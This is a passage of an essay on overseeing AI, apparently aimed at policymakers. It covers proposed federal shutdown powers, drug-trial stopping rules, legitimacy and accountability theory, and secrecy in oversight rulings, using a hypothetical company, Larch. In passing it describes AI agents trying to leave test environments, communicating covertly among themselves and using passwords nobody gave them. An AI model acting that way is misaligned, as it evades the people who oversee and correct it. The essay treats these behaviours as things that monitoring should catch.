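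The same month, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. This power concerns launches more than emergencies, so speed matters less and a prior hearing would be easier to arrange. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could cancel a Californian shutdown power before anyone used it. The senators had not published a text, and CNA reported in late October that the proposal had not moved forward.

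The FRONTIER Act in the House also contains an emergency shutdown power. As introduced, it would have given enforcement to a new under secretary of commerce and permanently displaced state laws. thezvi pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official took no interest in enforcing the act, nobody else could. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November to override only less strict state laws, which would let California act when the federal government didn't.

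The president could still veto any of these bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calculates that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and thinks this would be hard for AI legislation in general. He sees some signs that kill switches might be popular enough in both parties to win those votes.

### How a drug trial stops

Most of these proposals leave officials to interpret the hardest terms, such as "serious" and "imminent", during a crisis. Medical researchers are more disciplined in deciding when to stop something dangerous.

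In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, normally can't see how each group is doing. An independent data monitoring committee reviews these unblinded results at agreed times and compares them with stopping rules written before the trial began. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

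The sponsor decides whether to stop a trial, but the committee's advice can be very hard to refuse. In December 2006 the committee monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended ending the trial. Pfizer did so that day, although it had reportedly spent about $800 million on the drug. If Pfizer had continued, it would have had to defend those deaths to regulators, doctors and probably juries.

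Larch does the opposite, because its managers see all the test results and its panel sees only what they send. Copying the medical model would mean giving the panel the results before managers get them, or at least at the same time, so that managers couldn't convince themselves of a favorable reading before anyone else had looked.

### The O'Brien–Fleming rule

Stopping rules have to account for how often a committee checks the results, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee checks the results five times during the trial. If it stops whenever a difference that large between the groups would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, it will wrongly stop about 14% of such trials.

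In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that keeps the total risk at 5%. At each look, the committee calculates *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For five equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look *k* if *z*, ignoring its sign, is at least

2.04 × √(5/*k*).

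| Look | Share of the data collected | Threshold for *z* | Chance of a result this extreme if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The rule is extremely strict at first and close to the usual standard at the end. With a fifth of the data in, it allows stopping only for a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. This prevents researchers from abandoning a trial or declaring a drug a success because of unusual early results. Committees treat the thresholds as guidance, and many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

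### Why AI incidents rarely fit such rules

A drug trial compares two randomly assigned groups on an agreed outcome, such as death, with enough patients to measure the difference. When Larch 4 enters a hospital's network, there are no otherwise identical hospitals without it to compare against. The most important outcome may happen only once, so a rule that requires hundreds of observations would come too late. Larch may also have changed the model since it was last evaluated, in which case the old results may not apply to the current version.

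The strict early thresholds are also the reverse of what an AI emergency needs, because a halt may help only if it is ordered at the first review of the evidence. They suit trials, where early evidence is weak and there is usually time to gather more.

Statistics are more useful for near misses during testing, because developers run so many tests. Suppose Larch 4 normally tries to leave its test environment once in 10,000 runs, and then tries five times in the next 10,000. If the attempts were independent, five or more would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so Larch could reasonably stop and investigate. But agents that communicate with one another, as OpenAI's did, don't act independently. Odd events could go from a handful to hundreds within hours, and a rule based on the average rate would miss that.

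Writing the rule in advance is the part of the medical model that transfers best. Larch could name events that stop a test automatically, such as an unexplained connection to the internet, a deleted log or an agent using a password that nobody gave it. At OpenAI in June, the staff on call decided to let the suspicious cyber evaluation continue. An advance rule could have stopped it automatically and had someone else decide whether to restart it.

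Such a rule would produce false alarms. Larch would lose a few days of work if it stopped a test by mistake, but shutting down a product by mistake can leave clinics without a tool they depend on. Larch could therefore stop a test over one unexplained connection, while officials should need much stronger evidence before they halt a model already in use.

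## How legitimacy and accountability are assessed

An engineer, a panel or a state official may one day have the power to stop Larch 4. The people affected can ask what gave the decision-maker that right and who can hold them accountable for a mistake. Political scientists have studied both questions for institutions that voters don't directly control, and much of their work applies to AI oversight bodies.

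### A standard for institutions that nobody elected

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) asks when bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who have little say in them, have the right to rule. It sets the bar lower than justice, because people disagree so much about justice that if they supported only fully just institutions, they would rarely agree to support any. Calling an institution legitimate but flawed means that its critics should try to reform it rather than reject it.

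Buchanan and Keohane don't think the consent of governments is enough to make an institution legitimate, since many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They think the consent of democratic governments is normally necessary but still not sufficient, partly because democracies tend to neglect foreigners. That objection would apply to Larch's panel even if California's legislature approved it, because Brazilians would still have no say.

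Their own standard begins with three criteria. The first is minimal moral acceptability: an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. The second is comparative benefit: an institution should provide something people couldn't otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a much better alternative is feasible and not too hard to adopt.

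The third is institutional integrity, a reasonable match between what an institution does and what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

These criteria are matters of degree. An institution that does badly on one of them may still be legitimate if it protects people from serious harm and the alternatives are worse.

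Comparative benefit is probably the hardest criterion for an AI oversight body to meet, because the body must do better than the ordinary channel, not just better than no oversight. A panel that sees only management's test results may do worse than the ordinary channel, and so fail this criterion even if its members are honest and its procedures fair.

Outsiders usually can't check whether an institution meets these requirements, because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to be open to outside challenge. Outsiders need enough information to contest its decisions, its goals and even who should hold it to account. If the institution persistently withholds that information, outsiders may presume it is illegitimate, much as a buyer should suspect a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

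Openness works only if someone outside uses the information. Researchers did this kind of work when they found thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, as did Not For Private Gain when it asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, and how directors who sit on both boards had handled actual conflicts of loyalty. Because insiders can't predict what such groups will piece together, they have a reason to behave well even when nobody seems to be watching.

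Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so it can be applied beyond international bodies. It fits a company's panel less well, because a legislature can overrule the panel by passing a law.

### Input, throughput and output

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in decisions, and output legitimacy from policies that solve their problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which she judges by whether the process between input and output is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

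Larch's panel would have input legitimacy if the people who bear the risk had some say in its remit or membership. It would have throughput legitimacy if it heard from hospitals as well as Larch and explained its rulings. It would have output legitimacy if there were fewer successful attacks and not too many useful models were held back.

Schmidt argues that input (participation) and output (results) can partly make up for each other. Good throughput, the quality of the process, can't make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but a corrupt or incompetent process damages people's confidence in both. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she again calls throughput indispensable but no substitute for input or output.

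This should worry anyone who designs a company's oversight body, because good procedure is the easiest part for a company to supply. Larch could publish a charter, hold hearings and issue written reasons within months. Giving Brazilians a say, or proving that the panel had prevented an attack, would be much harder.

An oversight body can get some of its democratic input from other institutions. Schmidt describes the European Union as relying mainly on national politics for public participation, while its own institutions provide process and results. California's independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be similar, since nobody elects them but elected legislators wrote the law under which the state will recognize them.

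### Explanation, questioning, judgment and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens treats accountability as a relationship with four parts: explanation, questioning, judgment and possible consequences. He uses the term "forum" for whoever holds the other side to account, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor.

Suppose Larch's panel cleared Larch 4 and criminals then used the model to attack a hospital. The panel would be largely accountable if a committee of legislators could summon its members, ask why they discounted a worrying test and find that they had been careless. It would be fully accountable if someone could then remove those members.

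The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens points out that an ombudsman often can't punish an agency but can expose its conduct to a parliament that can. Consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation. They have to be possible, even if no one ever imposes them.

Consulting people before a decision doesn't count as being accountable to them. If a panel asked hospitals for their views in January, it might make a better decision in February, but the hospitals still couldn't hold it to account in April.

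Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. A forum can hold the whole organization responsible, or its head, or every member, or each person according to what they did. He considers the last option by far the fairest. Larch's panel could make this option practical by recording how each member voted and what evidence each had seen. Without that record, a member who objected to the launch would share the blame with the four who approved it.

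An oversight body can also face the "problem of many eyes", in which it answers to several audiences that want different things. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, may have to satisfy the other directors, an attorney general and the press. Adding another audience doesn't necessarily help. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, and that this did little for the people its policies affected.

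### Yoshino and Lemos's criteria

Yoshino and Lemos offer a more practical list, based on their service on Meta's Oversight Board. Besides protected funding, fixed terms and outside standards, they want binding decisions and published reasons. They also want the company to be required to respond publicly to recommendations as well as rulings.

They would also let the body control its own membership and give it a duty to act. Larch's panel might have every power it needed and still avoid an awkward case by declining to take it. The duty would require it to rule on Larch 4 if the model met the trigger. Critics could then use the published reasons to compare that ruling with the next one and ask why a similar model was treated differently.

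Most of these criteria are easier to check than whether a body provides a comparative benefit. But they mainly concern throughput, and a company could meet all of them without giving up much control. Larch, for example, could create a highly independent panel with binding power over customers' suspended accounts but none over launches, and it would still have chosen which of its decisions outsiders could reverse.

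Funding is another weakness of Meta's Oversight Board. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, Meta ideally wouldn't be its only funder. Other companies declined to join. He thinks they didn't want to give a competitor the credit. Some also told him they could read the Board's published opinions for free, so publication, one of his own criteria, made it harder to find more funders.

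Companies may also create such bodies only when they are in trouble. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, says other platforms considered something similar and decided their reputations weren't suffering enough to require it. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis, and a board created after a catastrophe can't have prevented it.

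Yoshino says he has seen no evidence for the charge that a company's board protects the company from regulation, and he points out that Meta's Board didn't stop the EU's Digital Services Act. He also thinks critics should compare the Board with what would exist without it. This is a fair demand, but it is a better reply to people who want to abolish the Board than to people who want legislators to do the job instead.

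Before he joined, he kept asking whether the Board's decisions would be binding. He now thinks its recommendations have had more effect, because many of the binding rulings corrected obvious mistakes that Meta was happy to fix. Recommendations probably wouldn't have more effect than binding rulings for Larch 4. Meta can act on a recommendation the next time a similar post appears, but advice that Larch ignores in February may be useless once the model's weights are public.

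### Five bodies compared

The table applies these tests as of December 2026. It covers comparative benefit under output and openness under throughput, since each pair largely overlaps. It omits minimal moral acceptability because that test doesn't distinguish the five bodies. California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria for recognizing IVOs, so the last row describes rules rather than conduct.

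| Body | Who authorized it (input) | What outsiders can see (throughput) | Evidence that it helps (output) | Who can impose consequences | Yoshino and Lemos's five main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Company directors, with terms agreed with state attorneys general | Little; its main documents and its proceedings are confidential | Two formal delays, with unknown effects | The OpenAI Foundation's board; courts, if an attorney general sues | Binding decisions; protected funding and fixed terms unknown |
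| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company | Little about its decisions; full trust agreement unpublished in October | Unknown | Fellow trustees; founders and other stockholders acting together | Binding choice of most directors; one-year terms; funding unknown |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Its charter, rulings and reasons | Restored posts and changed rules | Trustees of its funding trust, for misconduct but not for rulings | All five, though Meta is the only funder |
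| Super Intelligence Force | An elected president | Little so far | Unknown; its 120 days end in February 2027 | The president; Congress, by passing a law | None known |
| California's IVOs | An elected legislature and governor | Annual reports on methods, but not on each company's results | None yet | The state agency, in ways not yet known | Possibly outside standards; no binding decisions |

Meta's Board does best on process, but its decisions involve the least danger of the five. OpenAI's committee can stop the release of a frontier model, yet outsiders know far less about how it works. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard, that secrecy counts against the committee even if it has done excellent work. OpenAI could reduce the secrecy at little risk by publishing the consent and the contract that define the committee's powers, since neither document probably contains anything useful to an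 attacker.

OpenAI's committee is more accountable to the public than Anthropic's trust. Both can face consequences, but only the committee can face them at the request of a public official, who negotiated its terms and can go to court over them. The people who can dissolve the trust may want a launch that the trustees oppose.

The Super Intelligence Force has a better claim to input than any company's oversight body, because voters chose the president who created it. That gives Larch's chief executive a reason to take its requests seriously, but it doesn't establish what standard her model has to meet or how she can object if the Force applies the wrong one.

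### Counting vetoes, recommendations and credentials

People often count an oversight body's vetoes to judge it quickly, but a fall in vetoes can have good or bad causes. Suppose Larch's panel blocks three of ten launches in its first year and none in its second. Managers may have started holding back weak models because they expected the panel to refuse them, which would be a success and is the kind of anticipation Bovens describes. But the members may also have grown tired of arguing, or managers may have learned to design tests that the model would pass.

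The count is the same in each case, so outsiders need other evidence. They could check whether the safety files that reached the panel became more thorough, how often managers changed a plan after a question from the panel, and whether every model that met the trigger reached the panel in time. A log of requests and responses would show most of this, and for OpenAI's committee it would be more informative than the count of two.

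An adoption rate like the 75% that Yoshino and Lemos report for Meta does not show which recommendations the company refused. If a board makes 90 recommendations that are easy to adopt and 10 that require a sacrifice from the company, and the company adopts 72 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones, the adoption rate is 75% even though the company refused 70% of the hard ones.

In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Meta complied, although Yoshino says the Board feared that Hun Sen might respond by expelling Facebook from the country. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts, but Meta refused, which barely changed the rate at which it adopts the Board's recommendations.

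The rate also depends on how a board divides up its advice. Aswad and colleagues say the Board made more than 32 recommendations about one program, which gave posts by some prominent users an extra review before removal. That is around a tenth of everything the Board has recommended. For a better measure, someone outside both institutions could rate the importance of each recommendation before the company replies, then check a year later what the company has changed.

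Members' credentials show what they can understand, but not what information they receive, how many hours they work or whom they would be reluctant to disappoint. The judge found the Stanford professors on Oracle's committee insufficiently independent despite their excellent credentials. For Larch's panel, knowing whether members could order a test themselves and had ever done so would be more useful than knowing their credentials.

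### What people accept, and why

People may trust a body mainly because they like its decisions, so public trust may be a misleading measure of legitimacy, even though it seems a more direct one. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested this with 93 American Facebook users recruited online. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers chose the posts largely because an earlier group of users had disagreed about them.

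Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented. The researchers randomly varied the outcome and who had supposedly made the decision: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their combined scores could differ by up to 20 points.

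The expert panel scored about 1.7 points higher than the jury, although the researchers had expected juries to beat experts, and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. It also scored about 1 point higher than the contractors, but that gap could have been due to chance. The comparison with contractors is the most relevant to displacement, because contractors who apply the company's rules are the ordinary channel. So the experiment doesn't establish that people think experts have a better right to decide than the company's usual staff.

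Agreement with the outcome affected scores far more than the process did. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a decision raised the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the largest gap between any two processes. Pan and colleagues estimate that agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores.

Agreeing with a decision also had about the same effect whichever process produced it. An oversight body most needs legitimacy when its decision is unpopular, and the experiment found no sign that people who disliked a result accepted it more readily from experts than from anyone else. With only 93 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

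Participants also distinguished impartiality from trustworthiness. When asked to compare the four processes, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial, but only 30% named it as the most trustworthy, against 41% for the experts. A few were uneasy about the experts too, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Larch may find that the public considers an automated test fair but isn't reassured by it.

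The results may not carry over well to AI. The sample was small and more educated than the American public, and participants could read each post and judge it for themselves. Few people could judge Larch 4 for themselves, so they might rely more on who made the decision or, just as likely, on whether their political party liked it.

A more useful survey would measure what political scientists call diffuse support, the goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they dislike. Pollsters could ask the same people about Larch's panel before and after a ruling, then look only at those who opposed the ruling. If their trust collapsed, the panel's earlier popularity would have been a poor sign of its authority.

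### Publishing reasons without publishing the attack

An oversight body's written reasons let outsiders judge it, but in AI safety they can also help criminals. Buchanan and Keohane favor a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can rebut. They argue that further public discussion can correct the harm from too much openness, but that the public has no democratic response when unaccountable officials decide in secret. This argument is convincing for votes, conflicts of interest and most minutes, but not for instructions on breaking into a hospital's network, because discussion can't correct the harm once criminals have them.

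An oversight body should publish its reasons but withhold dangerous details. Larch's panel could announce that the model entered six of ten practice networks when the limit was two, and explain why the company's safeguards didn't change the panel's mind. It could leave out how the model got in. In some cases thieves might infer even from the figures that the model was worth stealing, and the panel could then say only that the result was over the limit.

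Delaying publication works well for flaws that someone can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Larch's panel could set a similar deadline and release its full reasons once hospitals have had time to act. The panel should fix the date in advance, because if it only promises to publish "when it is safe", it can easily postpone publication forever. On the day of the ruling, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full text, a short code that would no longer match the text if anyone changed a word.

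Delay is much less useful for biological risks, since a method for making a dangerous virus may still be dangerous in ten years. The alternative is to show the full evidence to reviewers with security clearance. In some British national security cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. If officials halted Larch 4 because of a classified test, a cleared engineer could similarly challenge the test for Larch. But special advocates normally can't discuss the case with that person once they have seen the evidence. An engineer under the same rule couldn't ask Larch's staff whether the alarming result had an innocent explanation.

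Someone also has to arrange access before it is needed. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two scientific journals leave out key details of experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The plan was to give the full versions only to people with a legitimate need, but officials struggled to find a practical way to do this. The following March, the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing them, though it was divided over one, and both appeared in 2012. A list of cleared reviewers, drawn up in advance, might have made the original plan workable.

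Secrecy doesn't rule out accountability in Bovens's sense, because the forum need not be the general public. A small group of cleared legislators could question Larch's panel about the hidden details and punish it for a careless ruling. This arrangement would still fall short of Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because nobody else could tell whether the legislators were asking the right questions.

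For that reason, the people who made a ruling shouldn't also make the final decision about how much of it stays secret. Since 2015, American officials have had to review significant opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance and release as much of them as practicable. An outside reviewer could do the same for Larch's panel and publish the number of rulings that remained partly secret. If the panel had withheld details from 2 of 20 rulings, outsiders could still judge its work fairly from the other 18.
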